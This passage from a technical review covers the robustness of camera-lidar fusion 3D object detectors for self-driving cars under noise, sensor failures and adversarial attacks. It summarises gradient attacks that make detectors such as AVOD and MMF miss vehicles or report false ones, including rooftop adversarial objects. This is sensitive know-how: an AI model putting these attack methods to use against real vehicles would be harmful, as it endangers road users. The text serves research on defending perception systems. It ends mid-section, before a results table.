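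The linear example fits this pattern. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ all equal 1, the lead is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. At the 2/1 split, an attacker needs a change of length 6/√5, or about 2.7, to cancel the lead through either source. At the 0.3/2.7 split, the attacker needs a change of about 5.7 through source 1 but only about 1.8 through source 2.

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to create such imbalances. Once a network can rely on one source, it gives that source a large weight and learns little from the other, whose margin stays small. They found that attacks on audio were more effective than attacks on video in an audio-visual classifier, even after three existing kinds of robust training, which their theory could explain. However, the bound is only a minimum, and the guaranteed resistance may be far below the actual one if the Lipschitz constants are large, as they can be for deep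 networks. The theorem also covers only a single choice between classes, whereas a detector makes thousands of linked decisions about boxes in each frame.

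## Experiments with random noise on one input

Kim and Ghosh followed their linear analysis with experiments on AVOD. They trained the detector on 3,712 KITTI frames, tested it on 3,769 others, and scored it on cars only. They repeated each noisy test five times with fresh noise and averaged the results. They skipped 2D detection, where the image usually dominates and a second sensor contributes less.

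### The noise

The main test adds independent Gaussian noise to every number in one source. For the image, the standard deviation is 0.75 × 255, or about 191, on a scale from 0 to 255, so about half of all colour values move by more than 128. For the lidar, the standard deviation is 0.15 metres for each of a point's three coordinates. This moves a typical point about 20 centimetres across the ground, or two cells of AVOD's bird's-eye-view map. The image noise nearly destroys the picture, but the lidar noise probably blurs a car's outline without hiding the car.

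A second test keeps only 16 of the lidar's 64 laser beams. Kim and Ghosh black out three of every four rows of pixels in the image to match this loss. The lidar half of this test is useful in practice because scanners with fewer beams are cheaper.

### Three ways to train on noise

Kim and Ghosh compare three training methods. All of them alternate between a clean batch of data and a noisy one, and they differ only in how they handle the noisy batch:

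- TrainASN adds noise to the image and the point cloud together, computes the loss and updates the network.
- TrainSSN makes two copies of the batch, one with a noisy image and clean points, the other with a clean image and noisy points. It runs the network on both, compares the two losses, and updates the network using only the copy with the larger loss.
- TrainSSNAlt skips the comparison. It adds noise to the image in one noisy batch, to the points in the next, and so on in turn.

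TrainSSN tries to minimise the MaxSSN loss directly. If noisy lidar raises the loss more than noisy images do, TrainSSN uses its noisy batches for lidar until the two losses are about equal. TrainSSNAlt always divides the noisy batches equally between the two inputs, and it takes less computation because TrainSSN needs an extra run of the network for every additional source.

### The latent ensemble layer

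Kim and Ghosh also changed how AVOD combines its features. A feature map consists of many channels, each recording one learned pattern across the scene. AVOD averages each camera channel with the lidar channel of the same number, which makes sense only if the two channels represent similar patterns.

The latent ensemble layer learns which channels to mix. It stacks all the camera and lidar channels z₁, z₂, … and computes each output channel j as

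ẑⱼ = φ( Σₖ wₖ⁽ʲ⁾ zₖ )

where the w are learned weights and φ is a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them towards zero, so each output draws on only a few inputs. One output might combine a camera channel with two lidar channels, and another might pass on a single lidar channel untouched. The weights stay fixed after training, so the layer cannot turn a source down when it becomes noisy.

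### Results

The table gives 3D results for cars of moderate difficulty under Gaussian noise. The last column shows AP when both sources are noisy.

| Fusion layer | Training | Clean AP | minAP | maxDiffAP | AP, both noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Clean data only | 72.74 | 41.84 | 22.42 | 26.35 |
| Mean | TrainASN | 66.68 | 52.72 | 12.72 | 47.71 |
| Mean | TrainSSN | 67.10 | 62.14 | 3.42 | 55.41 |
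| Mean | TrainSSNAlt | 67.61 | 57.61 | 8.73 | 56.24 |
| Latent ensemble | Clean data only | 67.69 | 53.95 | 0.98 | 41.46 |
| Latent ensemble | TrainASN | 64.75 | 58.25 | 0.85 | 63.47 |
| Latent ensemble | TrainSSN | 65.00 | 60.39 | 2.51 | 55.74 |
| Latent ensemble | TrainSSNAlt | 66.42 | 55.48 | 7.88 | 53.15 |

Standard AVOD loses 31 points when its weaker source is noisy and about 8 when its stronger source is. Kim and Ghosh don't report which source is weaker. TrainSSN raises the score by 20 points when the weaker source is noisy, without lowering the score when the stronger one is. In the linear model, however, shifting weight to reduce the effect of noise in one source always increases the effect of noise in the other. AVOD can avoid this tradeoff because its feature extractors also learn during the noisy training.

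TrainSSN leads TrainASN by 9.4 points in 3D, but the two are nearly equal when boxes are evaluated only from above, with minAPs of 78.90 and 78.37 respectively. The untreated network reaches only 58.02 on that task, so training on almost any noise seems to be enough for this view.

The linear analysis also predicts that TrainASN should do best when both sources are noisy. It does with the latent ensemble layer, but it comes last of the three with averaging, which Kim and Ghosh attribute to the combination of corrupted features and the rigid averaging step. Surprisingly, the TrainASN network with the ensemble layer scores 63.47 with both sources noisy and only 58.25 with one. Its training data included clean pairs and pairs with noise on both inputs, but never a noisy image with clean points, which may explain the lower score.

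In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh test a third fusion layer, which concatenates the features. Without noisy training, it has the highest clean score of the three, 74.88, and the lowest minAP, 30.27. Averaging ranks second on both, and the latent ensemble layer has the lowest clean score and the highest minAP. Choosing a layer by clean score would therefore have selected the least robust one, but three networks are too few to establish a rule, and the clean scores fall in a different order on easy cars.

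When Kim and Ghosh replaced Gaussian noise with missing beams and rows, they tested only the latent ensemble layer. TrainSSN again did best, raising minAP from 51.66 to 57.85. In both experiments they trained and tested on the same kind of corruption, so the results don't show whether a network trained to withstand Gaussian noise would also withstand missing beams.

### The cost in clean accuracy

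Kim and Ghosh claim robustness "while preserving the original performance on clean data" in their abstract, but their table contradicts this for moderate-difficulty cars. With averaging, TrainSSN lowers clean 3D AP from 72.74 to 67.10 and clean bird's-eye-view AP from 86.49 to 79.60. In the text, they describe the bird's-eye-view loss as small and don't mention the 3D loss, although they acknowledge in a footnote a "minor degradation" in exchange for robustness. The latent ensemble layer lowers clean 3D AP by about 5 points before any training with noise.

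The claim holds for the other two difficulty levels. Clean 3D AP under TrainSSN changes from 76.41 to 76.28 for easy cars and from 66.86 to 66.51 for hard ones. Damage to moderate cars alone would be a strange result of noisy training, and the scoring method may be partly responsible. KITTI's older formula, which Kim and Ghosh presumably used, samples precision at 11 recall levels. If a detector narrowly misses one of those levels, it loses that level's whole contribution, up to 9 points of AP. A tiny change in the number of cars found could therefore produce a drop of 5 or 6 points. The same effect could inflate some of the gains in minAP.

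The published confidence intervals cover the random noise in the tests but not the differences between training runs, so they don't resolve the question.

Kim and Ghosh report a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in their appendix. They took the AVOD trained on clean data, froze its feature extractors, and retrained only the later layers with TrainSSNAlt. Clean AP fell by less than a point, to 71.99, while minAP rose from 41.84 to 56.20. They preferred full training because it gives more robustness overall, but a developer who cares most about clean accuracy might choose fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning worked less well with concatenation, reaching a minAP of only 37.23.

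### Weaker noise and missing sensors, 2022

*DeepFusion* (2022) reports much smaller losses from much weaker noise. It tests its detector, also called DeepFusion, on pedestrians in the Waymo data, changing each pixel value or lidar reflection value by at most 2.5%. The detector's APH, a form of AP that also accounts for predicted heading, falls from 67.0 to 66.8 with lidar noise and to 66.5 with pixel noise. With both it is 66.6, slightly better than with pixel noise alone, so differences this small probably mean nothing.

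A lidar-only version of the network fell from 63.0 to 52.3 under the same lidar noise. *DeepFusion* presents the contrast as evidence that fusion makes a detector robust. It is at least evidence that the camera can help when the lidar noise is slight. But a loss of more than 10 points from a 2.5% change also suggests that this lidar-only network was unusually sensitive to noise.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* argues that noise like this almost never occurs on the road. It instead simulates faults such as mud on a lens, a lidar with a restricted view, and objects that return no laser points. Many of its tests use nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with six cameras around the car and a 32-beam lidar.

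TransFusion, the most robust of the three fusion detectors tested, depends far more on lidar than on cameras. Its mAP is 66.9 on clean data and 64.4 when only the front camera works. When the lidar returns no points, it scores 0, as do the other two fusion detectors. If each object has a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points, TransFusion's mAP drops to 34.6, about half its clean score, although the objects remain plainly visible in the images.

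TransFusion tolerates camera faults because it relies little on the camera, which improves its clean score only slightly. In the linear model, this corresponds to a small camera weight. A small drop in score under noise can mean that the network compensates well or that it barely used the noisy input, and the drop alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The same benchmark fine-tunes MVX-Net, another of the fusion detectors, on a mixture of simulated faults. On nuScenes, its average mAP under camera faults rises from 44.3 to 49.1, but its average under lidar faults falls from 26.4 to 24.6. The overall average improves, so that figure alone would hide the decline under lidar faults, where the detector was already weaker.

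### Where current detectors stand

By 2025, some detectors could work without lidar. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, compared published detectors on nuScenes with one sensor type removed completely. These are some of their mAP scores:

| Detector | Clean | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
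| BEVFusion (stronger of two versions) | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |

Training method, unlike clean accuracy, indicates which detectors still work without lidar. For example, CMT and MetaBEV both learned from data in which a sensor was sometimes missing. This resembles TrainSSNAlt, except that one input is blank instead of noisy. MoME, the new detector in the 2025 paper, is also trained this way and scores about 42.5 without lidar, 4.2 points above CMT.

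These scores can be compared with those that *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) lists for single-sensor detectors on the same validation data. CMT without lidar roughly matches PETR, a camera-only detector with an mAP of 37.0. TransFusion without cameras scores 61.6, lower than the 65.1 of its lidar-only version, which was trained without images.

Partial faults also do more harm when they affect the lidar than when they affect the cameras. *MSC-Bench*, a benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), covers six fusion detectors and 16 types of corruption, five of which affect only one sensor. Losing two to five of the six cameras lowered detection scores only a little, but losing 8 to 20 of the 32 lidar beams lowered them a lot. IS-Fusion had the best clean score, but CMT retained the largest share of its score under corruption.

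In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) report more detailed results for BEVFusion trained on clean data. Its mAP falls from 68.5 to 56.9 with 16 lidar beams, 47.3 with 4 and 11.3 with 1, but stays at or above 62 when the images have heavy blur, snow or darkness. Their own network separates the features that both sensors share from those specific to one, much as Kim and Ghosh separate z₃ from z₁ and z₂. Also without training on corrupted data, it improves on BEVFusion, scoring 55.3 with 4 beams and 22.8 with 1, though it still loses two thirds of its accuracy with a single beam.

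Other work from 2026 is harder to interpret for faults in a single sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average of 68.5 mAP across 20 types of corruption, compared with 74.9 on clean data, but an average over weather, sensor noise and motion can hide a large drop when only one sensor is affected. Zhao and colleagues test mainly snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, and the first three disturb both sensors. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) and *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) both add modules to existing detectors to handle damaged inputs, which suggests that the standard designs remain vulnerable.

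### Why surviving noise says little about an attack

As described earlier, an attacker's small changes add up across a unit's n inputs, to ε·m·n for weights of size m, while random errors mostly cancel. Independent noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts the sum by only about σ·m·√n, so the two shifts are equal when

ε = σ/√n

A colour image from Waymo's front camera has about 7.4 million values. In the extreme case of a unit that summed them all, changing each value by only 0.07 in a chosen direction would shift the sum about as much as Kim and Ghosh's noise, which has a standard deviation of 191. A unit that takes a 3 by 3 patch of a colour image has 27 inputs, and each would have to change by about 37. Where a real detector falls between these extremes depends on how errors build up through its layers, which a noise test doesn't measure.

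Training a detector on random noise doesn't necessarily make it robust to an attacker's perturbations. A network can remove much of the noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, because their errors are independent. But an attacker can choose a change that is similar across neighbouring pixels, which averaging leaves almost intact. Such a pattern is very unlikely to appear in five random draws, or even in five thousand.

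Missing-sensor tests resemble an attack even less. A network can learn a separate response to a blank image because it is easy to recognise, whereas a slightly altered image looks normal and contains no obvious sign that the network should rely on the lidar instead.

A detector could resist attacks but fail under random noise, or the reverse. The attack budgets described earlier allow pixel values to change by at most 2 or 16, far less than the noise Kim and Ghosh used. Kim and Ghosh left attacks on deep fusion detectors to later work.

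## Gradient attacks on the camera image of a 3D fusion detector

Gradient attacks on fusion networks began to appear in 2020. When Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik wrote *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception* (2020), the first version of their study of YOLO networks, they knew of only one earlier attack, by Yu and colleagues. That attack was on MFNet, which labels every pixel of a scene using a colour image and a thermal image. MFNet was vulnerable to the fast gradient sign method and PGD even when the attack changed only one of the two images. Because MFNet uses no lidar and does not predict bounding boxes, this result was only weak early evidence about camera–lidar detectors.

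In a pilot study, *Crafting Adversarial Examples on 3D Object Detection Sensor Fusion Models*, Park, Chen and Mao (2020) made AVOD miss 113 of 119 vehicles by attacking only its camera image. In 2021, Park and colleagues repeated the attack on thousands of frames and added a second attack that creates false objects.

They chose AVOD partly because it processes both inputs at once. Some other detectors, such as Frustum PointNet, run a 2D detector on the image before using the lidar data. Any existing attack on 2D detectors would defeat such a system, so attacking it would reveal little about fusion.

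They left the lidar clean because they consider camera attacks more realistic and lidar attacks on AVOD easier, though they report no lidar attack.

### Making an object disappear

AVOD gives each candidate box b a confidence C that it contains an object. To hide an object, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x₁ that minimises

Σ C(x₁ + δ, b) + λ‖δ‖₂, summed over all boxes b in B

where B is the set of boxes around the object. The first term falls as AVOD becomes less confident in those boxes. The second term is the penalty on the size of the change, and λ is its weight. (Park and colleagues write ε for this weight, but it isn't a perturbation budget.) They target the confidences from AVOD's second stage because attacking the proposal stage took more distortion.

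The attack is difficult because the attacker doesn't know B in advance. AVOD usually produces several boxes for the same car and removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident box and deletes the others that overlap it. Ku and colleagues set the overlap threshold for AVOD's final NMS step at 1%, so even a slight overlap is enough for a box to be deleted. Park and colleagues don't let their attacker see the deleted boxes or change the NMS step.

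Suppose AVOD has three boxes on a car, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and NMS keeps only the first. If the attacker lowers the first box's confidence to 0.1, NMS keeps the second instead, and AVOD still detects the car. The attack therefore greedily lowers the confidence of the top reported box until that box disappears, then moves to the box that replaces it, and stops when none is left. This removes every object in the image. To remove only some objects, the attacker masks the rest of the image and attacks several of the top boxes at the same time.

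An attacker with full access to the network could read all the boxes before NMS and attack them together, so the restriction probably weakens the attack.

### Creating an object that isn't there

To create a false object, the attacker reverses the sign of the loss so that confidence rises. The second stage only considers boxes that the proposal stage has passed on, so Park and colleagues also add a loss for the proposal stage and give it much more weight than the second-stage loss.

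They also forbid false objects where there are no lidar points. They describe this as a simple defence that any developer could add, but Ku and colleagues had already built it into AVOD, which discards empty anchors. Every false object in the experiment must therefore coincide with something the lidar recorded, such as a wall or a bush. The attack makes AVOD misclassify real points as a car or a pedestrian, which is a weaker result than making it detect a car in empty space.

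### Success rates

Park and colleagues picked 3,000 KITTI samples at random and attacked the objects that AVOD detected in them.

| Objects | Detected before the attack | Disappearance success | False-object success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10,920 | 94.17% | 89.1% |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 7,585 | 97.11% | 91.33% |

Under attack, the detector found only about 640 of the 10,920 vehicles. Ku and colleagues trained one AVOD network for cars and another for pedestrians and cyclists, so if Park and colleagues followed the original design, the two rows come from separate networks.

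The number of pedestrians and cyclists that AVOD supposedly detected is hard to believe. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) counts about 6,336 people in all of KITTI's labelled images, including cyclists and people sitting down. The class counts in *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) add up to almost the same total. On average, 3,000 of the 7,481 labelled images should therefore contain about 2,500 people, a third of the number supposedly detected. The vehicle count does not have this problem, because 3,000 images should contain about 13,300 labelled vehicles.

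One possible explanation is that AVOD ran with a low confidence threshold and many of the 7,585 detections were false alarms. Removing a false alarm improves the detector's output and is probably easier than removing a confident detection of a real person. The 97.11% is therefore less trustworthy than the figure for vehicles.

Success rates also don't measure how far the attack lowers an object's confidence. The attack stops as soon as AVOD no longer reports the object. If the threshold is 0.1, a car whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.09 counts as a success, the same as one whose confidence falls to zero. AP is calculated from the whole ranking of boxes by confidence, so if the evaluator kept low-confidence boxes, the car at 0.09 could still contribute to the score as long as few false boxes ranked above it. Park and colleagues don't report AP under attack, so their results can't be compared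 with Kim and Ghosh's AP losses under noise to see how much worse an attack is than random error.

In one direct comparison, a single digital patch, optimised over many images and pasted onto vehicles, hid 64.03% of them, while random-noise patches in the same places hid none.

### How much the image has to change

Since the attack has no fixed budget, the size of the distortion is at least as informative as the success rate. The median distortion per pixel was about 0.28 for making objects disappear and over 1.3 for creating false ones.

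The absolute size of the change is harder to interpret because Park and colleagues don't give the pixel scale or the exact formula. If 0.28 is a typical change on a scale from 0 to 255, it is far too small to see. But in the 2020 pilot, Park, Chen and Mao divided the L2 norm of the whole change by the area of the targeted vehicle. If the later study did the same, a vehicle of 5,000 pixels would have a total L2 norm of 1,400. Spread evenly over the vehicle, that is a change of about 20 per pixel for disappearance, and about 92 for a false object by the same calculation. Changes of that size would often be visible. The ratio between the two attacks is the same under either reading, but more information is needed to claim that the attack is imperceptible.

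In the pilot, Park, Chen and Mao also found that large vehicles in the foreground needed more total distortion than small ones in the background. The difference in distortion per unit area was not statistically significant.

They then tested whether coarser colours would destroy the perturbation. Reducing the image to two bits, or four levels, lowered AVOD's 3D AP on clean images from 73 to 67.65 and recovered 46 of the 81 vehicles the attack had hidden. A vehicle counted as recovered if AVOD found it with more than 10% confidence and an overlap above 50%, which is more lenient than KITTI's 70%. The attack wasn't designed to survive the colour reduction, and an attacker who expected it could probably do better.

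Park and colleagues think creating false objects takes more distortion than hiding real ones because AVOD relies mainly on lidar, which contradicts the image when no object is there. That may be part of the reason, but a false object also has to get through both stages of the detector, whereas a disappearance attack needs to defeat only one. For vehicles, the image may have little influence on the proposal stage, since AVOD detects cars just as well without image features there. Hiding an object from a camera-only detector might also be easier than making it detect a false one. Unless both attacks are tried on such a detector, the difference in distortion is only weak evidence about the role of lidar.

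### Which input AVOD follows when the two disagree

To test their suspicion, Park and colleagues took 600 samples and combined every image with every point cloud. This gave 360,000 pairs, all but 600 of them mismatched. They counted an object as found if AVOD placed a box at its location in the lidar scene. AVOD found 91% of the objects, and 19% of the boxes it reported matched no true object.

Park and colleagues conclude that AVOD does most of its detection with lidar, but that the image is an "Achilles' heel" through which an attacker can override the lidar. These claims are compatible because the first concerns ordinary images and the second concerns images designed to lower AVOD's confidence in a car. Suppose the lidar adds 4 to a car's score, ordinary images add between −1 and 1, and AVOD reports the car whenever the total is positive. Swapping one ordinary image for another then never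 affects the detection, so AVOD seems to ignore the camera. An attacker who adjusts hundreds of thousands of pixels in a coordinated way might still push the camera's contribution down to −5, making the total negative. AVOD's averaging step halves such an error but doesn't limit its size.

Park and colleagues write in a footnote that scoring the boxes against the image's scene instead would not have changed the final result, which makes the mismatch test harder to interpret. If this is literally true, AVOD would also have found 91% of the objects in the image's scene, and the test would show no preference for lidar.

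The other figures make this reading unlikely. Suppose each scene has ten objects and no two are in the same place. AVOD finds 9.1 of the lidar's objects. If these make up 81% of its boxes, it reports only about 2.1 other boxes, so it can find at most 21% of the image's objects. Some objects will coincide, by chance or because street scenes resemble each other, but hardly enough to raise 21% to 91%.

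Park and colleagues do report how often AVOD followed the image in the pilot, which included a smaller version of the test with 30 samples. AVOD found 81 of 107 objects where the lidar had them. It drew seven additional boxes, only two of which fitted a vehicle in the image. Perhaps the footnote means only that scoring by the image would have led to the same conclusion. The image-based score for the 360,000 pairs would have settled this, but Park and colleagues don't give it.

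Even the pilot's result is partly due to AVOD's anchor filter, which disadvantages a car that appears only in the image, regardless of what the network has learned.

The 91% is more informative than the comparison. For each of those objects, AVOD also processed the corresponding patch of the image, which usually showed something else, and still kept the detection. The learned layers evidently tolerate a wrong image quite well, but exactly how well is uncertain because Park and colleagues don't report the same two percentages for correctly matched pairs. Even with the right image, AVOD might have missed some of the remaining 9% and drawn some of the false boxes.

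### Blank images

Park, Chen and Mao also replaced one input at a time with a constant value. The table gives the mean AP of five trained models on KITTI's moderate difficulty level.

| Input | AP |
|---|---|
| Both inputs clean | 72.76 |
| Image filled with 0 (black) | 59.52 |
| Image filled with 125 (grey) | 40.08 |
| Image filled with 255 (white) | 25.11 |
| Lidar filled with 0 | 0.002 |

They take the much larger loss without lidar as further evidence that AVOD depends on it. But if AVOD filters its anchors after the lidar has been blanked, no anchors remain, and the score has to be close to zero even if the later layers use only the image.

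None of the three blank images contains any information about the scene, yet AVOD scores more than twice as high with a black image as with a white one. Missing information can't explain this difference, so the features from the white image must be disrupting the later layers, even though the lidar features are intact and AVOD can do reasonably well without a useful image. This supports the claim that the image can override the lidar, even without an attack. It also means that how much a network seems to depend on its camera can vary widely with the blank value used in the test.

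### A contrary result and the limits of one detector

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that the image dominated the prediction in their fusion networks. Park and colleagues attribute this to the design of those networks, which combine existing parts, such as a YOLO detector and a lidar feature extractor, and were not designed from the start for 3D fusion. As support, they cite AP scores of 71.88 for AVOD and 60.3 for Wang and colleagues' detector. However, the two scores probably don't measure the same task, because AVOD's score is for 3D boxes, while YOLO draws 2D boxes on the image.

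Both results may be right. AVOD builds its candidate boxes around lidar points, whereas Wang and colleagues' YOLO networks don't, and this design choice could easily make a detector rely more on one sensor.

Park and colleagues also cite *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) as evidence that MV3D, an older fusion detector, favours lidar too. But the version of MV3D rebuilt for that study's robustness tests left out the colour images, so the tests can't show a preference between the two sensors.

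This leaves AVOD as the only detector in the 2021 study, which Park and colleagues attribute to the lack of open-source alternatives. They retrained AVOD with several defences, including Kim and Ghosh's methods, and every version remained vulnerable to some degree. But these versions share AVOD's basic design, so the results are weak evidence about other detectors. *Fusion is Not Enough* points out that AVOD is an early model that uses a single camera view, whereas the newer detectors attacked in that paper combine several.

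## Whether the camera or the lidar input gives an attacker more leverage

Park and colleagues attacked only AVOD's camera image, so their results can't show whether its lidar input would have been easier to attack. A few other studies perturbed each input of the same 3D detector separately and reached different conclusions. Wang and colleagues found AVOD's lidar input more vulnerable than its image, while two studies from 2021 found other fusion detectors far more vulnerable through the image. Differences between the detectors probably explain some of the disagreement. But the attacks also differ, and researchers haven't agreed on how to judge whether a change to an image is as large as a change to a point cloud.

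### Matching pixel values with metres

Which input looks more vulnerable depends on how the researcher pairs the image budget ε with the lidar budget γ. At least four ways of pairing them are reasonable, and they give very different results. A researcher could, for example, start from ε = 2, the value Wang and colleagues used in adversarial training.

One way to compare the two inputs is to let the attacker change each by the same fraction of its range. A change of 2 on the colour scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.8%. AVOD's bird's-eye-view map is 80 metres wide, 70 metres deep and 2.5 metres high, so 0.8% is about 60 centimetres across the ground but only 2 centimetres vertically. This comparison measures how sensitive the network is to numerical changes in its inputs, but it also depends on how large an area the designers chose to map, which has nothing to do with robustness.

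Equal visibility is closer to the usual reasoning about images, where researchers choose a budget small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. But people don't normally look at point clouds, and the main purpose of the requirement is to keep the correct answer the same. Changing colours by 2 leaves every car where it was, while shifting lidar points can change where a car appears to be. Suppose a car is 4 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and an attacker shifts all its points by 0.3 metres along each of the three axes. A detector that drew its box exactly around the shifted points would overlap the true box by only 45%, below the 70% KITTI requires for a correct detection. With a shift of 0.15 metres the overlap is 66%, which is still too low. At these budgets, a lidar attack can lower a 3D score even if the network's boxes fit the perturbed data perfectly.

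Another way to compare camera and lidar perturbations is to measure each against its sensor's noise. If a camera's pixel values typically vary by about 1 and a lidar's distances by about 2 centimetres, which are rough but plausible figures, then ε = 2 corresponds to γ = 0.04 metres. This comparison would show which input is more fragile relative to the errors the network normally encounters. By this standard, the lidar budgets of 0.15 and 0.3 metres that Wang and colleagues used in training are roughly four and eight times too large to match ε = 2.

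Finally, the comparison could use attacks that take the attacker equal effort. Someone who can already rewrite the network's inputs needs no extra effort for either. For attacks in the real world, *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) argues that image attacks are simpler, need less computation and are easier to reproduce. Matching by effort would therefore allow a larger change to the image. The result would help predict which input an attacker would choose, but it wouldn't show which one the network handles worse.

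Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing detectors instead of inputs. If detector A loses more accuracy than detector B under the same image attack, but less under the same lidar attack, the comparison holds however pixel changes are converted to metres. Researchers can also place a single object in the scene, calculate what each sensor would record, and let the attacker redesign the object, so that its size limits both attacks.

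### AVOD's lidar input

Wang and colleagues attacked AVOD with PGD on 118 KITTI frames. The detector's mAP, measured only for cars, was 0.744 on clean data. Both inputs were very vulnerable, the lidar input even more so. But they report the scores under attack only in a plot and don't explain how they matched the perturbation budgets for the two inputs. They also state that perturbations of the two inputs aren't directly comparable, so their result is weak evidence that AVOD's lidar input gives an attacker more leverage.

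Comparing AVOD with Wang and colleagues' YOLO networks is safer, because both lidar budgets are in metres. AVOD was much more vulnerable to lidar attacks, so when they trained it on attacks, they used a lidar budget of 0.15 metres, half the 0.3 metres they had used for YOLO.

They suggest that the lidar format could be responsible. They argue that AVOD's bird's-eye-view map keeps each point's displacement, whereas projection and interpolation smooth away part of it in a depth map. This is slightly overstated, because the bird's-eye-view map rounds horizontal positions to 10-centimetre cells. Still, a point that moves 15 centimetres along either ground axis always lands in a different cell, and a vertical shift can change the recorded height.

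In a depth map, the same shifts have less effect. Moving a point sideways changes which pixels receive it but hardly changes its depth. If the point is on a car 30 metres away, moving it 30 centimetres along the beam changes its depth by only 1%. Most pixels also take their depth from the nearest lidar point, so an attacker can't set each pixel's depth individually.

This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Only AVOD builds its candidate boxes around lidar points, and the YOLO networks' 2D boxes depend less on depth. On KITTI, the early-fusion YOLO network resisted lidar attacks so well that Wang and colleagues suspect it barely used the lidar. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same detector once with each format.

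*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a newer study of lidar-only detectors, also finds differences between formats. It compares detectors that divide space into small 3D boxes (voxels) with detectors that divide it into vertical columns (pillars). High-capacity voxel-based detectors were more susceptible to structured changes in the points' coordinates. Again, the format may not be the only cause, because these detectors also had high capacity.

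### One object that both sensors record

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked MMF, a fusion detector that outputs boxes seen from above, by placing a digital object on a vehicle's roof and simulating what the camera and the lidar would record. They then followed the gradient to change the object's shape and colours until MMF missed the vehicle or reported a false one. The same object had to work on every vehicle in a dataset, with 12,284 in KITTI and 77,818 in XENITH, a dataset of daytime drives in North American cities.

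To attack through one input at a time, Tu and colleagues blocked the gradient from the other. The object still appeared in both inputs, but the optimisation accounted for its effect through only one. This differs from a true single-source attack, in which the other input stays clean. The image attack could presumably change the object's shape as well as its colours, and a change in shape would also have changed the lidar points.

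The table shows the share of previously detected vehicles that MMF missed and the share of attacks that created at least one false object.

| Object | KITTI, missed | KITTI, false | XENITH, missed | XENITH, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shape and colours | 5.68% | 2.01% | 5.06% | 4.15% |
| Optimised through lidar | 7.99% | 2.36% | 9.52% | 6.21% |
| Optimised through image | 26.06% | 3.40% | 42.81% | 10.78% |
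| Optimised through both | 32.76% | 4.38% | 43.15% | 11.77% |

The lidar attack hid only about 2 percentage points more of the vehicles on KITTI than a random object did, and 4 points more on XENITH. The image attack hid 20 points more on KITTI and 38 points more on XENITH. Tu and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed mainly because image features are easily corrupted.

The two attacks shared an object but were not necessarily equally strong. The attacker could paint the object in any colours but could shape it only within a limited box, and an object usually covers many more pixels than lidar points. Shape alone can still be effective. In earlier work that Tu and colleagues use for comparison, a rooftop object hid 31.85% of vehicles on KITTI and 23.80% on XENITH from a lidar-only detector. MMF resisted lidar attacks much better than that detector, probably because its image features corrected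 the lidar. The lidar features gave much less protection against the image attack.

The image attack also seems to survive some loss of image quality. On XENITH, compressing the images as JPEGs lowered the success rate of the attack on both inputs only from 49.76% to 49.60%, counting missed and false objects together. JPEG compression removes fine detail, and Tu and colleagues suspect that the adversarial object doesn't depend on such detail because it has to work from many angles.

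An attacker doesn't need to optimise an attack on the target dataset. An object optimised through both inputs on XENITH hid 12.64% of vehicles on KITTI, and one optimised on KITTI hid 14.20% on XENITH. Both hid a larger share of vehicles than the lidar attacks that Tu and colleagues optimised on the target dataset.

### How an image can create a distant false object

Some of the false detections appeared far from the vehicle carrying the adversarial rooftop object. Tu and colleagues trace these to the way MMF combines its inputs. MMF computes image features, then projects them into 3D and joins them with the lidar features by matching pixels to lidar points. A pixel corresponds to a whole line of sight, so two things side by side in the image can be tens of metres apart on the road. If the projection is off by a few pixels, features from the rooftop object can be joined to lidar points far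 behind it.

Such errors can happen in two ways. First, each image feature draws on a patch of surrounding pixels, so the object affects features outside its own outline. Second, a camera captures the scene in an instant, but a rotating lidar takes longer to complete a sweep, for example 0.1 seconds. A car carrying both sensors at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in that time, so the camera position used for the projection is out of date for some of the points.

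This explains where the false objects appear better than it explains how many there are. On XENITH, the attack through both inputs created false objects in 11.77% of cases, but the lidar-only detector, which has no image features to project, had them in 10.70%. On KITTI, the lidar-only detector had slightly more false objects than MMF. The image input therefore gives the attacker an advantage mainly in hiding vehicles.

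### Two more detectors, with a plain sphere as a control

Abdelfattah and colleagues also put an object on the roofs of cars, but they separated shape from colour more cleanly. They attacked their fusion detector's lidar input by changing the shape of a grey object, and its image input by changing the colours of a sphere. The control was a plain grey sphere.

The two detectors attacked on KITTI were EPNet and Frustum-PointNet. EPNet attaches image features to individual lidar points and processes both together. Frustum-PointNet finds objects in the image first, then examines only the lidar points in those directions. The table gives AP for boxes seen from above, for cars of moderate difficulty, and the share of detected cars that each attack hid.

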